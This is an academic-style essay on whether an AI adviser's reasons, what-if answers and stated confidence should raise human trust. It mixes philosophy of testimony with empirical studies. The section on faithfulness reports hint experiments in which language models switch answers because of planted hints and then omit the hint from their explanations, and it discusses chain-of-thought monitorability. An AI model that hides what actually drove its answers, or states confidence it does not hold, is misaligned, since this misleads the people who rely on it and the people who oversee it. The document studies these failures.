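People may turn to an AI because they distrust the human alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations, from wanting to know when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The options were an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Students chose adults most often (35%), then AI (28%). Those with less trust in the human options were more likely to choose AI.

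The design could produce this result even if distrust of people did not raise trust in AI. Students had to choose an option, and those who distrusted peers, adults and priests had only two left.

Landrum and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person rate a single adviser. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18). More sceptical people didn't rate ChatGPT as more competent, so distrust of doctors and nurses doesn't seem to lead to trust in AI generally. The researchers found this pattern while exploring the data, so it needs another test.

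What people want to know also matters. In another study, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, had 102 students use a slider to choose between an AI and a person for factual and social questions. They analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice as a running total that starts between two boundaries, one for each option. At each moment, the total changes by

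v × (length of time step) + random noise,

and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary. A bias towards AI from the outset would put the starting point closer to the AI's boundary. A preference that develops while the person considers the question appears in v, the average speed and direction of movement.

The students started almost exactly in the middle (0.52, where 0.50 is halfway). The total then moved towards the AI for factual questions (v = −1.26) and towards the person for social ones (v = 0.70). The AI was always on the left of the screen, but a preference for one side couldn't explain movement in opposite directions.

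The researchers also found that v correlated closely with the students' confidence (0.74). This is less impressive than it looks, because they measured confidence by how far students moved the slider and estimated v from choices that the same movement determined.

Neither adviser had given any advice yet, so the "evidence" in this model is whatever came to mind as students considered a question. They chose whom to ask based on what they already believed about AI and people. Reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence can influence someone only after they have decided to listen to an adviser.

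## If you need to hear the reasons, are you still trusting?

Suppose the local does decide to listen. The navigator reports a landslide on the other path, and the local thinks it over and changes course. Dorsch and Moll would count this as trust. There is a serious philosophical objection to calling it that:

1. To trust an expert about something is to believe it because the expert says so.
2. People who are persuaded by an expert's reasons believe it because of the reasons.
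3. So people who are persuaded by an expert's reasons are not, to that extent, trusting the expert.

If the objection is right, reasons replace trust instead of producing it.

The objection also affects how researchers measure trust. Dorsch and Moll treat switching to a system's answer as deferring to it, and deferring as an act of epistemic trust when the person has something to lose. But the switch percentage also includes people who adopt the adviser's answer after seeing for themselves that it is right. Many of the students who read an anonymous argument about the bat-and-ball problem gave up their wrong answer, and it would be odd to say that they trusted its author.

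### Depending on an expert

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins by noting that people believe many things without having the evidence themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He thinks these beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for instance that the expert has done the necessary research, and they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself.

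Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues got a given number in it.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A patient, for example, should not read up on an illness and then make their own diagnosis. Asking questions helps only a little, because a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious frauds. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) mentions a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications, and her patients presumably asked her questions. A layperson can also raise objections, but Hardwig thinks only the expert can judge whether they are good.

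This is awkward for Dorsch and Moll, who cite Hardwig to argue that if the model is treated as an expert, its confidence in a claim is a reason to believe the claim. Hardwig's account does fit the part of the hypothesis about stated confidence, since a layperson can use an expert's confidence without understanding the evidence. It fits reasons and counterfactuals less well, because his layperson often can't assess them.

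However, the local isn't a layperson. Hardwig contrasts talking to an expert with a dialogue among equals, and the hikers are closer to equals, since each is an expert on something the other knows little about. The local should defer to the navigator about how the software works, but needn't defer about landslides and rivers. This may be why Dorsch and Moll insist that the navigator's reasons be about the terrain.

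*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence. On this view, a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence for what the expert believes. Even if that is right, believing something because a geologist says so differs from believing it because you have followed the geologist's argument.

### Taking someone's word for it

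Keren (2014), in *Trust and Belief*, explains this difference with two speakers. Sandy says, "Take my word for it," and we believe her without weighing the other evidence we have. She can't complain that we should have weighed it, because complaining would take back her invitation to trust her. Evelyn gives us very good evidence for the same claim. If we believe it without weighing our other evidence, she can reasonably complain.

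In Keren's view, a trusted speaker gives us evidence and also a reason not to form our opinion by weighing certain other evidence. He calls this a pre-emptive reason, a term from the philosopher Joseph Raz's work on authority. A command from a legitimate authority is a reason to do something and also a reason not to act on some of our other reasons. Keren thinks that trust in general means not taking precautions against being let down, and that when we decide what to believe, the main precaution is weighing the evidence ourselves.

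He supports this with a puzzle about two people who have to diagnose the same patient. If each examines the patient and they then compare conclusions, they can sensibly rely on each other. But if each believes the diagnosis only because the other does, neither can keep believing it on trust once they find this out. The hikers would be in the same position if each took the north path only because the other seemed to favour it, since nobody would have looked at the map. Keren argues that other theories of trust can't explain why trust fails here unless they accept that trusting involves setting evidence aside.

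On this account, a navigator who mentions the landslide is behaving like Evelyn. The local who weighs that report against years of experience is relying on the navigator for evidence, but not trusting the navigator.

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) also uses pre-emption. She argues that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons, not just be added to them. Keren reads this as a claim about authority, not about trust as such. He thinks trusting a speaker means seeing it as acceptable to let their judgement replace your own, while treating someone as an authority means thinking it would be irresponsible not to.

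Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust in which we stop asking whether something will do its job. Climbers trust a rope in this sense when they stop thinking about whether it will hold. This account suits AI systems well because it doesn't require us to attribute goodwill to what we trust. But it makes it hard to count counterfactuals as a source of trust, since a local who still asks "What if it snows?" has not stopped questioning the navigator.

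The local's questions might come before trust and lead to it, even if asking them is not itself trusting. Similarly, a climber can inspect the rope carefully on the ground and then forget about it on the rock face.

### Should the local defer completely?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for letting an authority's judgement replace your own. If an adviser is more reliable than you are, mixing your judgement with theirs will make you less accurate than following them.

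Suppose the hikers disagree at 100 crossroads with two paths each, and the navigator is right at 80. A local who always defers takes the right path 80 times. A local who overrules the navigator at 20 randomly chosen crossroads can expect to take the right path only 68 times (64 when deferring and 4 when overruling).

But a sensible local wouldn't choose at random. Suppose the local overrules the navigator only at the 20 crossroads where they know something the map leaves out, and is right at 14 of these. The navigator would have been right at the other 6, which leaves 74 correct choices at the remaining 80 crossroads. The local therefore takes the right path 14 + 74 = 88 times, compared with 80 if they always deferred. The argument for complete deference works only if the local can't tell when the navigator is missing something.

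Lange rejects complete deference to AI and defends a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's output is one reason among others. A user should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
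- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this is closer to complete deference than the name suggests. The user checks for four kinds of problem and defers to the AI if there are none, rather than weighing its output against everything else they know.

Reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence could all help with these checks. If the navigator recommends the north path because the map shows a bridge, the local can tell that the navigator may not know about the spring floods. The local can then ask a what-if question to find out whether the floods would change the recommendation. Lange also points out that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt the way human experts do. An accurate confidence score could warn users instead.

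This is a good reply to the original objection because it gives reasons a role other than replacing trust. After learning that the navigator has allowed for the floods, the local may trust the navigator's word on everything else, but would not have done so without hearing that reason.

The reply assumes that people can carry out the checks. Lange worries that users will assume a successful AI has already taken their reasons into account. The hiring experiment gives some support to this worry, since seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more often, even when they had information the AI lacked.

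### Can people trust and stay on guard?

Another reply is that people can trust without lowering their guard completely. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people can trust one another *because* they watch for signs of being misled. They compare this to a busy street, where pedestrians pass close to one another without worrying, but only because everyone watches where the others are going.

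People can be vigilant about the source, asking whether a speaker is competent and honest, or about the content, asking whether the claim is plausible. The local does both when wondering whether the navigator can read a map and whether landslides happen on that slope.

This weakens the idea that trust must be unquestioning, and it seems true to how people treat advisers they know well. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. Sperber and colleagues hold that arguments are useful largely because they can convince people who would not accept a claim on trust, which is the same point the objection makes about reasons. Vigilance about the source fits the hypothesis better, because good reasons may be a sign that the navigator is competent.

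### Is reading an explanation a way of checking up?

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system without checking its outputs trusts it in a basic sense. In the fullest kind of trust, the doctor also believes the system is trustworthy and doesn't check for that reason. Ideally, the belief is justified and the doctor holds it because the system really is trustworthy.

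An explanation would therefore increase this ideal kind of trust only if it gave the doctor good grounds to believe in the system and so to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do this, because an explanation doesn't measure how reliable a system is, and studying one is a way of monitoring the system.

They give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a patient has skin cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the AI based its prediction mainly on parts of the image far from the lesion, and the dermatologist sensibly ignores the prediction. The explanation was useful because the doctor did not simply trust the AI.

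Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can instead increase a third party's trust in the AI and its user together. The patient has more reason to trust a dermatologist who can spot the AI's mistakes. Similarly, a third hiker following the other two could relax, knowing that the local was questioning the navigator at every crossroads. But the hypothesis is about the local's own trust in the navigator, and the local hasn't relaxed.

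The local might relax later, after hearing good reasons at several crossroads. Ferrario and Loi consider this reply but allow that explanations can affect trust only indirectly. Explanations may help developers find and fix errors, but users should then trust the improved system because of its test results, not the explanations.

This seems too strict. At each crossroads, the navigator's reasons give the local some evidence about the navigator, such as whether they check the weather or notice when a map is out of date. A record of right and wrong paths would be better evidence, but such a record isn't always available for decisions like a social worker's. Ferrario and Loi themselves accept a similar argument when they say that explainability can stand in for evidence about how reliable a particular doctor is with an AI, since such evidence is hard to get. Explainability could also stand in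 for evidence about an AI system's accuracy when that is hard to measure.

Still, good reasons may be weak evidence of competence. When people weren't told the right answers, misleading chatbots persuaded them about as well as helpful ones did.

### Is a good record enough?

Reliabilists think a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Durán and Pozzi discuss a version for AI called computational reliabilism, on which people can be justified in believing a system's outputs without seeing how it works. They can rely on signs that it usually gets things right, such as its technical performance, the science it draws on, and how well its results have survived scrutiny by other experts. At the crossroads, a reliabilist would ask how often the navigator's software had been right, who had tested it and how old its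 maps were, and wouldn't think the local needed to hear about the landslide.

Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, show that deference to the right people can develop without any reasons. They simulated a community of 376 agents, using real people's judgements of how likely 1,200 factual claims were to be true. In each round, every agent picked a claim and another agent to consult, then learned whether the claim was true. The score for each judgement was

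(stated probability − truth)²,

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and a lower score is better. If an agent gave a true claim a probability of 60% and the agent it consulted said 90%, their scores were 0.16 and 0.01. The first agent then became slightly more likely to consult the second again. Over many rounds, agents increasingly consulted those who were more accurate overall, and the effect was stronger when they pooled their experiences.

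The agents had to learn the truth after every round, which isn't always possible. A rule like this could also reward bluffing. Suppose two agents always favour the same answers and are right 70% of the time, but one states 70% confidence and the other 100%. The bluffer scores better whenever both are right, and so wins 70% of the comparisons, despite a worse average score (0.30 against 0.21, where lower is better). Douven and Kriegeskorte present their result as a description of how trust can arise, not as an argument that it is justified.

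Durán and Pozzi raise two problems for reliabilism about AI. A system can count as reliable overall and still make a rare but terrible mistake, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. People may also have only a few signs of reliability to go on, and could give those signs too much weight.

They also doubt that understanding an algorithm is enough, because an explanation of how it reached an output doesn't show that the output is correct. Their example is a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Knowing that it had used the curve of someone's mouth would give nobody a reason to think the person was a criminal. But it would give a judge an excellent reason to ignore the system, and the judge couldn't get that reason from the 95% figure. A good record may be enough to justify relying on an adviser,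 but knowing the adviser's reasons can still help people see when they should stop relying on it.

### What "trust" has to mean

Durán and Pozzi use "extra factor" for whatever trust involves beyond reliance, such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. The local might feel betrayed by a careless navigator but only disappointed by faulty software. Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, also describe a kind of trust that is optimism about someone's good nature and doesn't depend on evidence. The RCC hypothesis can't be about either kind, because Dorsch and Moll set moral trust aside and want people to respond to how well an adviser reasons.

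In this hypothesis, trust also can't mean believing something *only* because an adviser says so, because then the objection would succeed whenever a reason is convincing by itself. The hypothesis needs a definition closer to the "rational choice" account that Durán and Pozzi discuss, in which trusting someone means judging that they are likely to do what you expect. By that definition, you trust an adviser if you expect them to be right about things you haven't checked and are willing to act on that expectation. Some philosophers would call this mere reliance, but it includes a belief about the adviser that someone who follows advice because they have no alternative may not hold.

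Under this definition, reasons can produce trust without replacing it. The local still has to take the navigator's word that the landslide happened, and hearing that reason may make them more willing to accept the next recommendation without an explanation.

To test whether reasons produce trust, experimenters could have an adviser give reasons for nine recommendations and none for the tenth. If they do, people should follow the tenth more often than people who heard no reasons, even when both groups have seen the adviser be right equally often. The closest evidence so far is discouraging, since AdviceAI's earlier useless advice lowered people's ratings of it but had no detectable effect on how far they followed its later advice. But that experiment varied the quality of the earlier advice, not whether it came with reasons.

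## Do an AI system's reasons, what-if answers and confidence reflect how it decides?

Suppose the navigator recommends the north path because the local was already leaning that way, and only afterwards finds a landslide on the other path to justify the recommendation. The landslide is real, so the local still has a good reason to go north. But the local can't tell from it how the navigator will choose at the next crossroads, so it is a poor reason to trust the next recommendation.

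An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. Peleška and Krutský want to add faithfulness to Dorsch and Moll's approach as a "fidelity condition", to rule out explanations that are generic or too simple. Dorsch and Moll assumed that the machine can't mislead. That is reasonable when a separate program such as LIME produces the explanation, because its output may be inaccurate but still depends on what the model does. But a language model usually writes its own explanation the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the answer.

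### Can a machine have reasons?

Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that AI systems should give reasons because somebody has to be responsible for decisions that rely on these systems. Often this means putting a person in charge of each decision. That person can be responsible only if they understand enough about what they are doing, so they need an explanation of the system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues focus on cases where the person and the system disagree. For example, a social worker who thinks a child is safe, but sees a system recommend an investigation, needs to know the case for investigating. Baum and colleagues think reasons are especially well suited to providing this.

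Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explanation methods can't reveal a model's reasons, and considers two kinds of theory about what reasons are. The first holds that people's reasons are states that cause or dispose them to act. But having a reason also involves seeing something as counting in favour of the act, and it is unclear how a model's internal states could amount to that. The second holds that giving someone's reasons means showing what made their decision look good from their own point of view, which makes sense only for a decision-maker with concerns and beliefs we can recognise. A loan model may give income a large weight, but it has no view about why a lender should care about income. Graff would call the outputs of these methods causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons could create false expectations and over-reliance.

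Dorsch and Moll can accept much of this if they separate two senses of "reason". A *motivating* reason is what led someone to decide as they did, while a *justifying* reason is a fact that supports the decision, no matter who notices it. A landslide supports taking the north path even if the system that reports it has no concerns or beliefs. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a similar position about science, arguing that explainable AI can provide justifying reasons for the outputs of systems that nobody fully understands. Peters points out that some uncertainty is unavoidable even when people do all the work.

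But this reply weakens Dorsch and Moll's hypothesis that good reasons make an adviser seem trustworthy because they show that it reasons well. A reason that justifies a decision but played no part in it doesn't show that the adviser reasons well.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people also differ from machines because human reasons are often regulative, which roughly means that people who give a reason tend to act in line with it afterwards. For example, a navigator who claims to avoid slopes with recent landslides will look foolish if they choose one the next day. The paper is responding to researchers who argue that human decisions are as opaque as an AI's, so the simple reasons we accept from people should be good enough from machines too. Researchers can test whether an AI system's later decisions tend to match the explanations it has given.

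### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness plants a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is B.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
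4. Count how often the model's explanation mentions the hint in those cases.

*CRoS* (2026) gives an example in which seven models correctly answered 1 to a number-sequence question, then changed their answer to 0 when a hint pointed there. Most justified 0 without mentioning the hint. Two mentioned it, including one trained with the paper's own method, which rewards a causal link between a model's written reasoning and its answer.

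*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, acknowledge hints that influence their answers. The models had 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was somebody's opinion. In an earlier study with the same kinds of hint, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

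These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The difference between models is much larger, so some models do seem more faithful than others.

Whether people learn about the hint also depends on which text they read, because the final answer usually doesn't mention it. In a simpler count of keywords, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but final answers are often short, so the hint may be one of many things they leave out. Keywords can also appear without any admission that the hint had an influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which studies the same gap, counts a hint as acknowledged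 if related words appear, so a model that wrote "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" would count as acknowledging the hint.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models. It measured how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference was above zero for every model, but roughly ten times as large for some as for others. With complex hints, which the models had to work through before they could use them, nearly all the models showed little influence from hints they didn't mention. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with a difference of 17 percentage points.

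This pattern makes sense, because a model that needs several steps to use a hint will tend to write them down. But a model can use the user's own opinion without working anything out, so its written reasoning may not mention that influence. This is a problem for someone seeking advice, such as a social worker who has typed "I think this family is fine" and would particularly want to know whether that sentence decided the recommendation.

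The hint test has limits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. The test also covers only the cause that researchers planted, so an explanation could mention the professor and still be wrong about everything else.

### Does the explanation predict the next answer?

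Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test. If an explanation describes how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to changed questions. For example, a local who hears the navigator say "I avoid paths with recent landslides" should be able to predict what the navigator will do when a landslide blocks the ridge. The students in Hase and Bansal's study did a version of this task, with feature charts and if-then rules as the explanations.

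Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model judged real cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether someone in the old American census earned more than $50,000, and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted its answer to a similar case, in which at most two facts were different. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

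gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9/30, or 30%.

The explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%, so they carry information about how the models decide. Most of the predictors' mistakes remained, though. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the changed case wrong after reading them.

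In one of the misleading cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to its stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A person who had just stated that principle would probably have noticed the conflict, or at least felt some pressure to explain it.

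In the results on income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the person's education changed and about 1.25 times as likely when their occupation changed, but changes of sex, race or age made no difference. These results don't support the worry that misleading explanations generally cover up prejudice with respectable principles. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts most relevant to the task.

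### When people do the predicting

The predictors in that study were AI models, and people may benefit less from the same explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, an older model, would answer yes-or-no questions. They made each prediction after seeing its answer to a related question, then predicted again after seeing its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

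Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the question a second time. But the explanations clearly misled people in some cases. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. The model didn't, and the participant had predicted this correctly before reading the explanation. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question.

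Hong and Roth also had an AI judge make the same predictions, and it agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would agree about half the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* suggests that AI judges are poor substitutes for people partly because they often predict a model's answer by solving the task themselves and barely use the explanation. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, so a judge who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several sets of questions, AI judges scored above 70% before seeing any explanations or examples, which means they were already reproducing many of the model's mistakes. Mayne and colleagues' formula accounts for a high starting score, but it can't show what a human reader would have learned.

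### Explaining everyday behaviour

The studies described so far used exam questions and tidy profiles. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was describing a piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said the code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

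Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether edits like this would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at it, and the improvement carried over to planted hints, which they had not been trained on. Teaching the models to write full explanations worked less well. Their explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident counterfactuals that were often wrong. A system trained to fill in Dorsch and Moll's template could likewise learn to write convincing what-ifs faster than it learns to write true ones.

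It is unclear whether models have special access to how they decide. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by training two small models on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, which suggests no special access. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right.

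Reading a model's internal activity isn't yet a good way to check its explanations either. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong AI predictor three tools for reading that activity, and none helped it predict the effects of edits better than it could from the conversation alone.

### Asking for the smallest change

Dorsch and Moll's template needs the system to name a change that would have led to a different decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had already asked seven language models to do this, and checked the answers, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). In one task, a model predicted from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then said what would have changed its prediction. The researchers showed it the changed profile in a new conversation to see whether the prediction changed.

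It did for 97% of the profiles on average, but the changes were much larger than they needed to be. When asked what would make it predict a house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often gave the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer may be true, but it doesn't show which of those features matter.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the prediction changed for only 36% of the profiles. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the stronger ones were not consistently better, so progress in general ability alone may not solve the problem.

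Peleška and Krutský object that it is hard to define which alternatives are "nearby". A definition is necessary, but it isn't enough. Mayne and colleagues gave the models a precise definition of distance, and the models still failed. Three other definitions, which they tried with one model, made little difference. A definition is also harder to find outside a table of numbers. Counting changed facts, as the 2026 study did, treats a different sex and a different number of working hours as equally large changes. Counting doesn't help with Dorsch's example of one more phone call to a child welfare service, since the importance of a call depends on who rang and what they said.

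A system can answer what-if questions without asking the model about itself. When someone asks, "What if the river is high?", the system can rerun the case with a high river and report the result. A program can also try many changes to find the smallest one that would alter the decision. What-if answers are easier to get right than reasons because anyone who can run the system can check them.

### Would it give the same answer twice?

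Running the changed case gives a reliable answer only if the model is consistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

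Small error rates add up over several answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A counterfactual needs at least two answers, one for the real case and one for the changed case. An error in either could produce a difference that the user would wrongly attribute to the changed detail.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, so a system that works from written facts may be steadier. In the 2025 experiments on counterfactuals, one model's predictions barely changed across 50 wordings of the income task, except close to the line between the two predictions. This is a problem because the smallest changes that flip a prediction end up close to that line. A designer could deal with this by running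 each case many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and reporting a what-if only when the difference is large.

### How much does stated confidence reveal?

Peleška and Krutský object that designers often have no confidence figure for a single case. This is less of a problem with language models, which will produce a percentage for any case on request, but that percentage may not be meaningful.

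Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on simple judgements, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, and had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They then measured how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The usual score for this tends to be higher when a model is better at the task, so they used a measure that corrects for it.

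The measure starts with the model's skill at telling the two kinds of sentence apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model calls 84% of the positive sentences positive, and wrongly calls 16% of the negative ones positive, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. The researchers then calculate the d′ that a perfect judge of its own answers would need to produce the same confidence ratings. This is called meta-d′. If it is 1.5, the ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information available to the model, and 0 means that they don't help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

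The three models' ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so their stated confidence was informative, though never ideal. The models also generally became more cautious about giving an answer when the instructions described that answer as risky. This suggests that they can take uncertainty into account when they decide, as well as when they rate their confidence.

These results concern discrimination, not calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored it by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline of random guessing with suitably low confidence.

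For example, someone who guesses among four options and always claims 25% confidence has an average score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time and always claims 100% confidence scores 0.30, which is worse. The model is still the more useful adviser, but only if its user ignores the percentages.

Small models' stated confidence is much less reliable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, with the worst failures on questions where the model's internal probabilities indicated uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Someone who runs a small model on an office computer to keep clients' data private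 should probably hide its stated confidence.

### Confidence that ignores what the model has computed

A model may contain a good estimate of its own accuracy and state a different one. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for both in models' internal activity, where a quantity such as "likely to be right" can correspond to a direction. The models had a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but the direction for stated confidence was almost unrelated to it, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The stated percentage has the same fault as an unfaithful reason, because it doesn't express the information it appears to express.

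The researchers then read the accuracy signal and adjusted the model's activity so that its stated confidence matched the signal. This greatly reduced the calibration error, which shows that the model contained useful information about its own accuracy. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital or council that rents a model from a developer doesn't have.

Training can also help, but not always. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including one that addresses models' tendency to ignore the answer they have just given when stating their confidence, and another that trains the answer and the confidence separately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to teach a small model to base its confidence on how consistently it gave the same answer. The preregistered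 method failed, and the researchers got it to work only with changes they made afterwards.

Dorsch and Moll's template also includes the confidence the system *would* have had if the footbridge were closed. A designer can get this figure by running the system on that case. But if the system is overconfident about open footbridges, it will probably be overconfident about closed ones too.

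## Should designers try to raise perceived trust?

Dorsch and Moll think perceived trust is worth raising mainly because people don't benefit from an accurate system if they reject its advice. Even an overconfident system may be right more often than its user, who then loses out by ignoring it.

Raising trust risks over-reliance. Anything, such as an unsupported statement of certainty, that raises trust whether or not the advice is right will lead people to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice.

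### When does more trust lead to better decisions?

Suppose an explanation makes people 20 percentage points more likely to adopt a system's answer when they disagree with it, whether or not it is right. An extra switch corrects a mistake if only the system was right, and creates one if only the person was right. If s is the extra switching, a is the system's accuracy and u is the user's, the share of right decisions changes by

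s × [P(only the system is right) − P(only the user is right)] = s × (a − u).

The cases where both are right count equally towards a and u, so they cancel out. The table shows the results for 100 decisions if the user alone would be right 70 times and the two make their errors independently.

| System's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 1.4 | +4 |
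| 80% | 4.8 | 2.8 | +2 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 5.6 | −2 |

Over-reliance rises in every row, including those where decisions improve. Even in the top row, the extra trust does more harm than good if a new mistake is more than about four times as bad as one the system corrects. The real balance may also be worse than the one calculated from the formula, because in the hiring experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning increased agreement most when people knew something the AI didn't.

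Dorsch and Moll aren't very worried about over-reliance, because the people who use these systems at work are generally experts. Experts may be harder to sway, but they also have less to gain from trusting the system. Extra trust in a system with 80% accuracy would help someone who is right 70% of the time, but the same increase would lead someone who is right 85% of the time to make one more wrong decision in every 100.

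### Reliability without moral trust

Earlier in 2024, Dorsch and the philosopher Ophelia Deroy had argued in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that nobody should try to build morally trustworthy AI. They hold that moral trustworthiness requires both reliability and doing the right thing for the right reasons. They think this takes either emotions or an understanding of moral norms, and that current AI has neither. They therefore consider it unethical to encourage moral trust in AI, because AI can't deserve it.

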